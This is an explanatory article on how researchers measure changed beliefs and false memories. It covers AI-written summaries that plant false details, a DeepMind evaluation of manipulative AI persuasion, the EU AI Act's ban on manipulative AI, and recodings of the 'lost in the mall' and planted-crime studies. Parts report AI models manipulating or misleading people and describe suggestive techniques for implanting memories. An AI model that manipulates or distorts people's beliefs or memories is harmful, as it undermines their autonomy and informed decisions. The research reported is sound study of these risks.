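# Measuring whether AI changes what people believe and remember: lessons from false memory research

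## What counts as a changed belief or memory

False memory research is the study of how people come to remember events that never happened, or that happened differently. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used leading questions, written accounts, family stories and doctored photographs to alter what volunteers report about car accidents, childhood outings and crimes. Researchers now run similar experiments with artificial intelligence (AI), in which a chatbot, an AI-written summary or an AI-edited picture supplies the false detail. Others measure whether a conversation with an AI shifts people's opinions or choices. The main result is usually a single figure, such as the percentage of participants with a false memory or the number of points by which a belief moved. The same data can produce very different figures, depending on what the researchers count as a change and what they compare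 it with.

Suppose a woman watches a video in which a car passes a stop sign and hits a pedestrian. The next day she reads an AI-generated summary of the video that mentions a yield sign. When a researcher asks her which sign was at the junction, she answers "yield". Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) put volunteers through much the same sequence in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*.

Her answer has several possible explanations. The summary may have changed her memory, so that she now pictures a yield sign. She may never have noticed the sign and reasonably trusted a text that claimed to describe what she saw. She may have guessed, and if the test offers two signs, about half of guesses will be "yield". Or she may remember the stop sign but have given the answer she thought the researchers wanted. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such answers demand characteristics.

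The difference between these explanations matters in court, where a witness whose memory has changed may sincerely repeat the error, while one who merely trusted a document can retract the answer on learning that the document was unreliable. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reviews earlier experiments in which researchers warned participants that an account might contain errors or came from an untrustworthy source. The warnings reduced the misinformation effect, which is the drop in accuracy about an event after a person encounters misleading information about it. Some of the wrong answers in experiments without a warning therefore probably come from people who relied on the text and would stop doing so if they had a reason to.

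### Belief, memory, report and behaviour

A belief is a person's acceptance that something is true or that an event took place. For false memory researchers, a memory is the experience of recollecting the event, often with images and a feeling of living through it again. Most people have both for most of their past, but they can believe an event happened without remembering it. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of birth, which people believe happened to them but do not recollect. A false belief is the acceptance that a false event happened, without any reported recollection of it. A false memory is a report of remembering something that did not happen or happened differently.

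A report is what a person says, writes or ticks when asked, and behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a statement or moving money. Researchers can observe reports and behaviour directly, but they have to infer beliefs and memories. The answer "yield" is a report, and researchers could infer more than one thing from it.

Behaviour needs to be measured separately, because a person can report a changed opinion without acting on it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI model. They then faced two tasks, one that invited a commitment in principle and one that involved real money.

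Every study also needs an outcome definition, a rule for which answers, ratings or acts count as a changed belief or memory. In the stop-sign case, a researcher could count everyone who answers "yield", only those who add that they remember seeing the yield sign, or only those who describe it without a prompt. A stricter rule can lower the count but not raise it. The systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* notes that researchers differ considerably in how they define and measure false memory, and that results have varied widely.

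Researchers use the word "misinformation" in studies of both memory and belief, which makes the two outcomes easy to confuse. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, found the word in the titles, abstracts or other metadata of 118 academic papers from 2011 and 3,380 from 2023. Before 2016, the largest established group using it was psychologists who studied memory, and eyewitnesses were one of their main concerns. Most of the later growth came from research on people who read, believe and share false claims on social media. A finding that "misinformation" affected people may therefore be about a witness's memory of a scene or a reader's opinion of a news story, and evidence of one effect doesn't establish the other.

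### From plausibility to belief to memory

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how a false memory forms, and *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the main ones. In Ira Hyman and Erica Kleinknecht's account, a person first accepts that the suggested event is plausible, then builds a picture or story of it, and finally mistakes this for personal experience. Giuliana Mazzoni and colleagues later added belief as a separate step. In their account, a person who finds the event plausible comes to think that it probably happened, and only then takes the accompanying images for a memory.

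Alan Scoboria and colleagues tested whether the steps are nested, meaning that people who remember an event also believe it happened, and people who believe it happened also find it plausible. Their participants rated ten possible childhood events for plausibility, belief and memory. The belief rating equalled or exceeded the memory rating 95.7% of the time, as the nested model predicts. So an experiment that moves people one step may not have moved them further. Someone who concedes "that could have happened to me" does not yet believe it did, and someone who says "I suppose it did, if my mother says so" has a false belief but no false memory.

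The remaining 4.3% are more than noise, since people can remember an event without believing it happened. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget vividly recalled an attempt to kidnap him as an infant, and he still had the image after learning that his nanny had invented the story. When Mazzoni and colleagues asked 1,593 undergraduates whether they had a memory of an event that they did not believe had happened, nearly a quarter said yes.

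Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) deliberately produced such memories in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*. Twenty volunteers were filmed as they watched a researcher perform 26 simple actions and copied each one. Two days later they saw a video of the session, which the researchers had doctored to add two more actions. The volunteers then rated, on separate 8-point scales, how strongly they remembered performing each action on a list and how strongly they believed they had performed it. The list also contained "new" actions, which the volunteers had not performed and the video did not suggest. About four hours later the researchers revealed which clips were fake and collected the ratings again.

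| Mean rating | Belief before disclosure | Belief after | Memory before disclosure | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed actions | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Fake actions | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| New actions | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

After the disclosure, belief in the fake actions fell to the level of the new ones. Memory ratings also dropped but stayed 1.18 points above those for the new actions, a statistically significant gap. A researcher who had measured only one of the two would have reached a different conclusion about whether the disclosure undid the video's effect depending on which one they chose. The sample was small and the memory questions always came first, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

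In the same experiment, the share of "nonbelieved memories" depended on how they were defined. Clark and colleagues counted one whenever the memory rating exceeded the belief rating, and 14.2% of the ratings met that rule before the disclosure. The share fell to 10.8% when they required a gap of at least two points, and to 5.8% with three points. The result for the fake actions also needs a comparison. Before the disclosure, the one-point rule gave 15% for the fake actions and 17.5% for new actions, about which nobody had suggested anything, so the 15% alone is not evidence that the video had an effect. After the disclosure, the figure for the fake actions rose to 42.5%, while the figure for the new ones stayed at 17.5%.

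### Errors about where a memory came from

The last step in Hyman and Kleinknecht's account is a source error. Source memory is memory of where information came from. According to the influential source-monitoring framework, people mostly have to infer the source, because memories contain no label of their origin. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story as sound without pictures and so attributes it to the radio rather than television. People also go by what is likely. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, they may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even though they don't remember reading it there.

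According to the theory, the woman may have remembered both "stop" from the video and "yield" from the summary, but attributed "yield" to the video. Her original memory would then be intact, and her mistake would be about where "yield" came from. Asking "which sign was it?" cannot reveal this, so a researcher has to ask where she encountered each sign and allow the answer "in both places".

People also guess when asked about the source of an idea. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas, and which elaborations of those ideas, they had produced with AI. It used a statistical model to separate source memory from guessing. When source memory failed, participants guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for elaborations. Someone with no source memory would therefore have labelled about 60% of the AI-assisted elaborations correctly, so a raw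 score would have overstated what that person remembered.

### The effect as a difference from a baseline

People make mistakes about signs without any help from an AI. The effect of an AI is therefore a difference:

effect = outcome rate with the AI − outcome rate in a stated comparison group

The baseline is the rate in the comparison group, which should consist of comparable people who did not receive the influence being tested. The surest way to achieve this is to assign participants to groups at random.

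Suppose researchers show 400 people the video with the stop sign, then randomly divide them into four groups of 100. Of the people who read a faulty AI summary, 40 answer "yield", compared with 15 of those who read an accurate summary, 22 of those who read nothing, and 38 of those who read the same error in a text by a human clerk. The faulty AI summary therefore increases errors by 25 percentage points relative to the accurate summary, 18 relative to no summary, and 2 relative to the clerk's text. The 25-point difference is the largest because an accurate summary reminds people of the stop sign, so they make fewer errors than people who read nothing. Someone who wants to know whether AI errors are worse than human errors needs the 2-point difference.

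This kind of effect is also a net figure. An 18-point difference could mean that the summary led 18 people in a hundred to the wrong answer, or that it misled 20 and made 2 others suspicious enough to get the sign right. We cannot tell from the difference which people the summary affected, or whether any one person who answered "yield" would have done so anyway.

Studies that compare ratings before and after an intervention still need a comparison group, because ratings drift. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the mean belief rating for the new actions rose by 0.63 between sessions, although nobody had suggested that the volunteers had performed them. A comparison group can also be influenced. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants information cards that favoured one side of the question, as the AI model did with the other participants. They therefore measured what a conversation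 adds to one-sided reading, not the effect of a conversation on someone who has read nothing.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A difference from a baseline measures how much people changed, but not whether anyone wronged them. To judge that, researchers look at how people were influenced. Akbulut and colleagues use persuasion as the broad term for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is a separate category because it forcibly restricts the person's options.

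Manipulation in this sense can fail, and a good argument can change people's minds a lot. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separately measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy", since both manipulation and good arguments may contribute to the change. The separation is useful for cases like the faulty summary, because under the Google DeepMind definitions an accidental error is neither manipulation nor deception, even if it misleads many witnesses. Sim, Eiger and Kohno have "manipulation" in their title, but they stress that AI can distort memory without adversarial intent.

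Regulators need these measures because the law now refers to such effects. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one "that they would not have otherwise taken". It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. All of these conditions must be met, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The ban covers systems that have a distorting effect as well as those meant to distort, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission's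 guidelines still allow "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

The legal phrase about a decision people would not otherwise have taken requires a comparison with a baseline. Authorities have had little chance to work out how to prove that people would have decided differently. The ban became enforceable on 2 August 2025, and about six months later no authority had announced any enforcement, according to a companion article in the Future of Privacy Forum series.

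Developers have also set their own thresholds. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviours in direct interactions, in ways that could lead to severe harm. It therefore includes beliefs, whereas Article 5 requires a distorted decision. Neither text mentions memory. Article 5 would cover a summary that left a witness with a false recollection only if the system had used a banned technique and the recollection had shaped a harmful decision.

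## The "lost in the mall" interviews: one dataset, rates from 4% to 35%

In the early 1990s, some adults in therapy reported recovering memories of childhood abuse, and critics suspected that therapists had planted them through suggestion. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus wanted to know whether anyone could plant a memory of an entire event. In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) tried to plant a harmless one, of getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five. Six of the 24 participants (25%) came to report remembering at least part of the event. Defence lawyers, including Harvey Weinstein's, have since used the experiment to cast doubt on accusers' memories, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025).

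An Irish team repeated the experiment with 123 people and reported a rate of 35%. Two British psychologists later reviewed the team's transcripts and reported 4%. Both rates come from the same data, so the whole difference comes from what each group counted as a false memory.

### The procedure

Each participant takes part with an older relative, usually a parent or sibling. The researchers interview the relative first, asking for three real events from the participant's early childhood that were not traumatic and that the family does not often talk about. They also ask where the family used to shop, who went along, which shops the child liked, and whether the child ever got lost on such a trip.

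The researchers use these answers to write a fourth, false story. One Irish participant read about running ahead to the sweets aisle of a Dunnes Stores at age five, losing sight of their mother, crying, and getting help from an elderly lady. Each participant receives all four stories in a booklet, with the false one always third, and believes that the relative supplied all of them. Under each story, participants write what they remember of the event, or that they do not remember it.

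An interviewer goes through the four stories with the participant one to two weeks later, and again one to two weeks after that. The interviewer is friendly but presses for detail. In the Irish study, the suggested prompts included "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". At the end of the second interview, the researchers tell the participant that they invented one of the stories and ask which one.

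In 1995, seven of the 24 participants claimed some memory of the false event in the booklet. One changed her mind at the first interview, and the other six kept to their claim through both. Their false memories were thinner than their real ones. On a ten-point scale of clarity, five of the six gave the false event an average of 2.8 at the first interview and 3.6 at the second, compared with 6.3 for the true events both times. (The researchers had failed to collect one of the sixth person's ratings.)

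When asked which story was invented, 19 of the 24 participants chose correctly, but they may not all have doubted it. One woman worked it out by elimination because she was certain of the other three events, and she went on describing how she had walked around the dressing rooms looking for her mother.

Loftus and Pickrell called their result "an existence proof" and made no claim about how many people could be misled. One convincing case is enough for that, but estimating a rate requires a larger sample and a clear rule for counting memories. With 24 people, a 95% confidence interval around a rate of 25% runs from about 12% to 45%. The counting rule was also loose, because a "partial" memory could include speculation about how and when the event might have happened.

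### The replication and its coding scheme

In *Lost in the Mall Again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues set out to fix both weaknesses. They preregistered the study by publishing their methods and planned analyses in advance, and stated that any rate between 15% and 35% would count as a successful replication. Of the 186 people who began, 63 were dropped because their relatives thought they might once have got lost in a shopping centre, which left 123.

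They also wrote definitions for the transcript coders. In a full memory, the participant substantially remembers the event and is at most unsure of minor details. In a partial memory, the participant remembers parts of the event and may speculate about the rest, but the account has to contain "some element of memory (however minor)". Someone who only speculates, for instance that they would probably have been upset, is coded as having no memory. This is stricter than the scoring in some earlier studies. According to an article in The Psychologist, researchers in those studies scored people as having a partial false memory if they merely accepted that the event had happened.

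By these rules, 18 people had a false memory in the booklet, 24 at the first interview and 43 at the second. Those last 43 make up the 35%, but only 10 of them (8% of the sample) had a full memory, and the other 33 (27%) had a partial one. One participant whose booklet response was classed as a partial memory only vaguely remembered that the elderly lady was nice and that it was a relief to see their mother again.

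### How far the coders agreed

Two researchers independently coded each account. Psychologists usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two coders would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

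Murphy and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 for agreement between the two coders. If both coders sorted the accounts of the false event in the final proportions (8% full memory, 27% partial and 65% none), they would agree on about 50% of the accounts by chance (0.08² + 0.27² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.60 would then mean that they agreed on about 80% and disagreed on about 25 of the 123 accounts. These figures are only illustrative, because the coders also sorted accounts of the true events and the paper doesn't report a separate kappa for the false one.

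Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Disagreements between "full" and "partial" didn't affect the 35% figure, which included both. When the coders were split between "partial" and "no memory", a third coder, always one of the two lead researchers, decided whether the case counted towards the 35%. All the coders were authors of the paper and knew its hypotheses, although none coded their own interviews.

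In *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) note that researchers generally want a kappa of at least 0.8, or sometimes 0.7. They criticise Murphy's Irish team for not drawing attention to its low kappa. This is a little unfair, since the team lists the low kappa among its limitations and recommends asking participants directly because of it.

### What the participants said

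At the end of the second interview, before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered each event, yes or no. The aim was to let participants "have the final say", according to *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same people. Only 17 of the 123 (14%) said they remembered getting lost. Another 64 (52%) said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. Their belief was false but fairly reasonable, because they thought a parent or other close relative had told the researchers about the event.

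The published agreement figures make it possible to work out who disagreed with whom. Kappa between the coders' verdicts and the participants' own was 0.46. With 43 people on the coders' list and 17 on the participants', kappa reaches 0.46 only if all 17 are also among the 43. If a single one were missing, it would be 0.42. So the disagreement ran in one direction, and the coders found a memory in 26 people who said they had none. When Murphy and colleagues counted belief as well as memory on the participants' side, kappa was 0.23. By the same arithmetic, about 19 of the 26 believed in the event without remembering it, and about seven neither remembered nor believed it. (This assumes that all 123 people answered both questions.)

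The coders were not necessarily wrong about the 26, because people seem to reserve the word "remember" for something firmer than a faint image. Participants also claimed to remember fewer of the true events than the coders judged they did, 75% compared with 87%. But the gap was much wider for the false event, where participants endorsed 17 of the coders' 43 cases. A stricter standard for "remember" would exclude more weak memories than strong ones, so it may explain some of why the gap was wider. It cannot explain the participants who did not even believe the event had happened.

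Participants were also cautious when interviewers asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how willing they would be to testify in court that each event had happened. Those whom the coders judged to have a false memory gave the false event an average of 3.5 and the true events an average of 6.7. Those who themselves said they remembered the false event gave it an average of 5.3.

### What observers thought

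Murphy and colleagues then tested how outsiders judge such accounts. They took extracts from 111 of the second interviews and recruited 1,006 people online to act as mock jurors. Each juror read one person's account of a true event and another person's account of the false one. For each account, they answered yes or no to whether the event had happened, whether the person remembered it, and whether the person believed it had happened.

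The jurors decided that the person remembered the false event 39% of the time. For the same 111 people, the coders' rate was 32% and the participants' own was 12%. The jurors' figure looks close to the coders', but they were often talking about different people:

| Coders' verdict on the extract | Jurors: the person remembers it | Jurors: it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 73% | 70% |
| Partial memory | 50% | 63% |
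| No memory | 31% | 56% |

The coders had put about two-thirds of the extracts in the "no memory" category. If the jurors were spread evenly over the extracts, more than half of their "remembers" verdicts were for extracts in that category. Two judges can therefore produce similar rates while disagreeing about which people remember.

The last column is also weaker evidence that false memories convince people than it seems. Most jurors thought that the event had happened even when the coders found no memory in the account. One likely reason is that the interviewer introduces the event as "the time that you got lost" in the extract that Murphy and colleagues print. The jurors had no warning that anything might be false, and they had to answer yes or no from a page of transcript. The paper gives their verdicts only for the false event, so readers cannot compare how often they accepted the true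 and false events. Szojka and colleagues add that real jurors hear cross-examination and a defence lawyer who tells them to doubt the witness.

### From 43 false memories to five

The Irish team published its data and transcripts, so Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, who had criticised this type of study before, could read what the 43 people had said. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), they broke the false story into six core details: being about five, being lost for an extended time, crying, the particular shopping location, getting help from an older woman, and rejoining the family. For each detail, they recorded whether the participant recalled it explicitly, recalled it differently, was uncertain, did not recall it or never mentioned it.

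On average, the 43 people explicitly recalled 1.47 of the six details. Drouin and colleagues report averages of 2.70 for full memories and 1.09 for partial ones. Nobody recalled more than four details, and thirteen people, all with partial memories, explicitly recalled none. The central detail was being lost, which 20% of those with a full memory and 58% of those with a partial one did not recall.

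Andrews and Brewin also looked for real events in participants' accounts. About half of the 43 described a similar but different experience of their own, such as getting lost in another shop. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they quote one participant who did not really remember the suggested event: "But me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence."

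They concluded that only five of the 43, or 4% of all 123 participants, could reasonably be said to have a false memory. Szojka and colleagues explain that they applied three tests in turn. They removed people who might be describing a real event, required a minimum number of core details, and considered whether participants themselves said they remembered. Neither that commentary nor the magazine article gives the number left after each test, but the other published figures narrow the possibilities.

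Possible real events appeared in five of the 10 full memories and 17 of the 33 partial ones. Removing those memories leaves 21 people, or 17% of the sample. Counting only the five with full memories would give 4%. The match with the reported 4% may be a coincidence, because Szojka and colleagues describe different tests, based on core details and self-report, which would also leave about five people. If about half of the 17 people who said they remembered were describing real events, eight or nine would remain, and requiring a minimum number of core details could easily remove a few more.

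| What counts as a case | People | Share of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| The participant claims to remember the event or believe in it | 81 | 66% |
| The coders see a full or partial memory | 43 | 35% |
| The coders see a memory, and the account contains no possible real event | 21 | 17% |
| The participant claims to remember the event | 17 | 14% |
| The coders see a full memory | 10 | 8% |
| The case passes all of Andrews and Brewin's tests | 5 | 4% |

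Chance differences in who took part cannot explain this spread. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap: about 27% to 44% for the coders' figure and 2% to 9% for the strictest one.

### Real events and borrowed details

The test for real events lowers the rate the most, and the two sides disagree about it most sharply. In *Still Lost in the Mall*, Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), including Loftus, argue that people build all memories partly from other material. A false memory should therefore contain scraps of real experience, general knowledge and guesswork, and finding them does not make it a true memory. Loftus and Pickrell described the same process in 1995, in which a person combines a real visit to a mall with the suggestion of having been lost there and eventually remembers the combination.

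But Loftus and Pickrell also had to answer the objection that some participants might really have been lost as children. They replied that they had asked about one occasion, in a particular place with particular people, that ended with a rescue by an elderly person, rather than about being lost in general. By that standard, someone who describes getting lost in a different shop has not produced the planted memory, so Andrews and Brewin were right to remove them.

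The argument about reconstruction applies only if these participants mixed the two events. Andrews and Brewin write that all of them clearly distinguished their own experience from the suggested one. But their paper's abstract also reports that the people with a possible real event recalled more of the suggested details than the others did, although they tended to remember them differently. That could mean that some had borrowed from the suggested story, or only that real occasions of getting lost also involve tears and helpful strangers. A reader of the transcripts could sort the 22 accounts by whether the person places a suggested detail inside their own event.

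Murphy and colleagues had also checked for real events and found far fewer. They looked for people who reported the memory in the booklet, claimed it again at the end and still stood by it after learning of the deception. Only three did, and removing them lowers the rate from 35% to 33%. But this check would miss many real events, because a person who once got lost in another shop can still agree that the Dunnes Stores story was invented.

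### Whether counting details is fair

In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, Murphy and Greene (2025) object to scoring memories by the six core details. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary of their argument, a perfect score was unattainable because people rarely state their age when telling a story about themselves, and none of those with a full memory mentioned being five. The count also gives the name of the shopping centre as much weight as being lost, and it ignores any vivid detail that was not in the original story.

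One of the transcripts supports them. The participant had remembered nothing at the previous interview, but now had "snapshots" of running down the stairs into a shop, realising that Mom wasn't there, and staying with a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt. The participant did not think there had been any upset, did not know how old they had been, and could not remember the reunion. This account would score at most three on the six-detail count, yet it reads like a memory. Andrews and Brewin may also have undercounted the participants who recalled being lost, since the one who remembered the relief of finding mother again presumably remembered being lost too, even without saying so.

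To interpret the score of 1.47 out of six, we need to know how many details people recall from true events. If they explicitly recall only a quarter of the details in a relative's account, 1.47 is normal and we can conclude little from it. If they recall most of them, the low score weakens the case that participants remembered the false event. Andrews and Brewin counted details only in the accounts of the false event, so nobody has yet made this comparison. Their coding was also no more reliable than the Irish team's. Szojka and colleagues report a kappa as low as 0.49, with substantial disagreement on two of the six details.

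Still, the objections to counting don't justify the 35% figure. Thirteen people explicitly recalled none of the suggested details, and 26 of the 43 said they did not remember the event. The 35% is best read as the share of people who, after repeated encouragement, said something that trained coders judged to show at least a trace of memory. The 4% is the share who passed several demanding tests at once, and a person who failed one of them could still have had a false memory. Only 14% themselves claimed to remember the event, and some of them may have been thinking of a real one.

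Both replies also argue that the exact rate matters less than the critics suppose. Murphy and Greene say there is no single true rate, and that even 4% would be important in theory and in law. Wade and colleagues say the important point is that suggestion can plant an event at all. This is a fair defence of the 1995 paper, which claimed only that, but it helps an expert witness less, because a jury will hear "one person in three" very differently from "one in 25". Szojka and colleagues accept that the basic finding replicates but doubt that recoding the transcripts can ever establish which definition is correct. They want researchers to study real cases instead, and consider it inappropriate to use any of these rates to estimate how many abuse allegations rest on false memories.

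### Nobody went without the false story

Every participant in both studies read the false story, so there was no comparison group and none of the rates in the table measures the story's effect. The researchers instead relied on a relative of each participant to confirm that the event never happened. If it didn't, nobody should remember it, and the baseline should be zero.

That assumption is doubtful for an event as common as this one. A third of the people who began the Irish study had to leave because a relative thought they might have been lost in a shopping centre, and relatives can also forget such events. Among the 123 who stayed, 31% described a similar experience of their own. Without any story from a relative, some people would probably still report a fragment that coders would call a partial memory if an interviewer spent two sessions asking them about getting lost in a shop. If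 10% did, the false story would account for 25 of the 35 percentage points, but if 25% did, it would account for only 10.

The coded rate of false reports rose from 15% in the booklet to 35% at the second interview, but reports of the true events also rose, from 75% to 87%. People had more to say about both once someone pressed them, so the change over time can't replace a comparison group. In the 1995 study, false reports did not rise. Murphy and colleagues suggest that their own interviewers may have encouraged participants more strongly to imagine the event, but neither team randomly assigned people to different interview styles, so this remains a guess.

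The participants' own answers are slightly better evidence. Of the 105 people who reported no memory of the false event in the booklet, nine said at the end of the study that they remembered it. The planted story may have changed what they remembered, or they may have spent a month thinking back over their childhoods and recalled a real event in a different shop.

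## Planted crimes and pooled estimates: how coding rules changed the rates

Getting lost in a shop is so common that some participants in the mall studies may have been describing a real experience their parents had forgotten. Parents are less likely to forget an assault that brought their child into contact with the police. *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (Shaw and Porter, 2015) reported that 70% of students who were falsely told they had committed such a crime developed a false memory of it. Other psychologists later recoded the transcripts and put the rate at 26% to 30%.

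### The crime interviews

Shaw and Porter sent questionnaires to the caregivers of 126 Canadian undergraduates. Seventy students qualified because their caregivers described at least one highly emotional event from the student's early adolescence, but no police contact and nothing like the events the researchers planned to suggest. The first 60 took part. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that they had committed an assault, an assault with a weapon or a theft between the ages of 11 and 14. They told the other half that they had injured themselves, been attacked by a dog or lost a large sum of money.

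Shaw interviewed each student three times, about a week apart, for around 40 minutes. She described a true event and then the false one, adding the name of a real friend and the city where the student had lived. Nobody recalled the false event at first. She told the students that most people can retrieve lost memories if they try hard enough, guided them through imagining the scene, and asked them to visualise it every night at home. If a student asked whether a detail was right, she might say it sounded like what their parents had described.

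By the third interview, 21 of the 30 students who were told of a crime (70%) and 23 of the 30 who were told of another event (77%) met all six criteria for a false memory:

1. In the final interview, the participant indicated that they remembered the event by reporting details about it.
2. The account included false information from the interviewer, at least the location and the friend who was supposedly there.
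3. When asked to tell everything from start to finish, the participant gave a basic account with more details than the interviewer had supplied, and at least ten in total.
4. The participant had not recalled the event as soon as the interviewer first mentioned it.
5. The participant had not talked to their caregivers about the questionnaire.
6. After learning that the event was false, the participant said they had believed that they had forgotten it and that it really happened.

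### How six criteria can be lenient

Shaw and Porter called this definition "very conservative", but none of its criteria directly measures whether the participant remembers the event. Under the first, reporting details counts as remembering. The fourth and fifth help to rule out real memories and information from parents. The sixth is about belief, and a participant who trusted their parents' supposed account but never recalled anything could honestly answer yes.

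Only two of the six criteria affected the final count. Fifty of the 60 students gave at least ten details, and 44 of those 50 said they had believed in the event. Shaw and Porter counted all 44 as having false memories.

Someone who has spent three interviews imagining a scene can easily supply ten details about it. In *Psychologists clash over how easy it is to implant false memories*, Oxenham (2018) quotes an example from the psychologist Kimberley Wade. A participant might say that a classmate was probably wearing a red T-shirt, as he often did, and that the event must have happened on their street, near the house. According to Wade, this guess would count as six details even if the participant then added that they could imagine the event but didn't remember it. Two coders counted the details very consistently, but they could have done so whether the details were guesses or memories.

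The criteria did not require the participant to describe the police either. Eight of the 21 students with a supposed memory of a crime gave no details of the police contact, although it was part of the story they had been told. The 21 students were also unsure of their memories, rating their confidence in the false event at an average of 2.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.30 for the true one. Shaw and Porter acknowledge that they did not separate false memories from false beliefs, and that some students may have answered the final question about belief as they thought they were expected to.

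### The recoding and Shaw's reply

In *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2017), Wade, Garry and Pezdek gave the transcripts to two trained judges who did not know the hypotheses. The judges applied Shaw and Porter's coding scheme and two others that separate memory from belief. One of these came from a 2004 study by Stephen Lindsay and colleagues, who counted a memory only if the participant seemed to believe that they were remembering the event, and put participants who only described images of it in a separate category. The other came from Alan Scoboria and colleagues' analysis of eight studies, described below.

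| Coding scheme | Crime: memory | Crime: belief or images only | Other event: memory | Other event: belief or images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Porter | 21 (70%) | 3 (10%) | 22 (73%) | 3 (10%) |
| Lindsay and colleagues | 9 (30%) | 13 (43%) | 6 (20%) | 16 (53%) |
| Scoboria and colleagues | 8 (27%) | 13 (43%) | 11 (37%) | 6 (20%) |

(Wade and colleagues give 26% for the eight people in the last row because they add two rounded percentages.)

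For the crimes, the "memory" and "belief or images only" columns add up to 73% under Lindsay's scheme and 70% under Scoboria's. The original 70% is therefore close to the combined share of students who remembered the crime and students who believed it happened or pictured it without remembering it.

The range of 26% to 30% looks more precise than it is. The two alternative schemes give similar rates for the crimes, but 20% and 37% for the other events. The judges initially disagreed about a fifth of the reports and usually settled on the stricter category. If they had always settled on the more lenient one, the rates for the crimes would have been 33% and 43%. The sample was also only 30 people, so the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 17% to 48%. The recoding is good evidence that 70% is too high for memories, but it doesn't establish the exact rate.

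Wade and colleagues also showed more than 300 untrained online readers transcripts that Shaw and Porter had classed as false memories. The readers rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the participant had experienced remembering the event. In two experiments, transcripts that the judges also classed as memories under Lindsay's scheme averaged 66 and 52, while those the judges had reclassified as "images only" averaged 17 and 22.

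This suggests the stricter coding is closer to what most people mean by remembering. But the researchers had told these readers about the procedure, so the readers knew the event was only a suggestion. The mock jurors in the mall replication, who had no such warning, saw memories in many accounts where the coders saw none. Readers' judgements may therefore depend on what they know about the interview.

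According to Oxenham, Shaw replied that there was no reason to expect laypeople to be good at identifying false memories, and that she had deliberately coded the data differently. She meant the study to contribute to research on false confessions, where she did not consider the distinction between belief and memory particularly relevant. She also pointed out that under every coding scheme, a significant number of participants came to believe they had committed a crime that never happened. Shaw has since accepted that it would have been useful to code beliefs and memories separately as well, but she argues that only the participants can know whether they are remembering something.

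Her defence supports a claim about belief, because an innocent suspect who becomes convinced of their guilt may confess without remembering anything. But the defence does not justify the phrase "rich false memories". If participants are the best judges of their own memories, their low confidence also counts against the 70% figure.

Some of the events may also have been real. Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, cite a British survey in which almost half of 11- to 17-year-olds reported committing at least one criminal act. They add that the examples in Shaw and Porter's paper include minor scuffles, which parents might never have heard about. Nobody recalled the event immediately, which makes it less likely that the memories were real, but a student could have remembered a real fight after weeks of trying. Shaw and Porter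 had no comparison group of students who tried to recall a crime without first being told they had committed one.

### One scheme for eight studies

Averaging the published rates from different studies makes little sense if each team counted something different. For *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (2016), Scoboria, Wade and colleagues instead collected the original transcripts of 423 participants and recoded them all with one scheme. The false events included riding in a hot-air balloon, spilling punch on the bride's parents at a wedding and putting slime in a teacher's desk.

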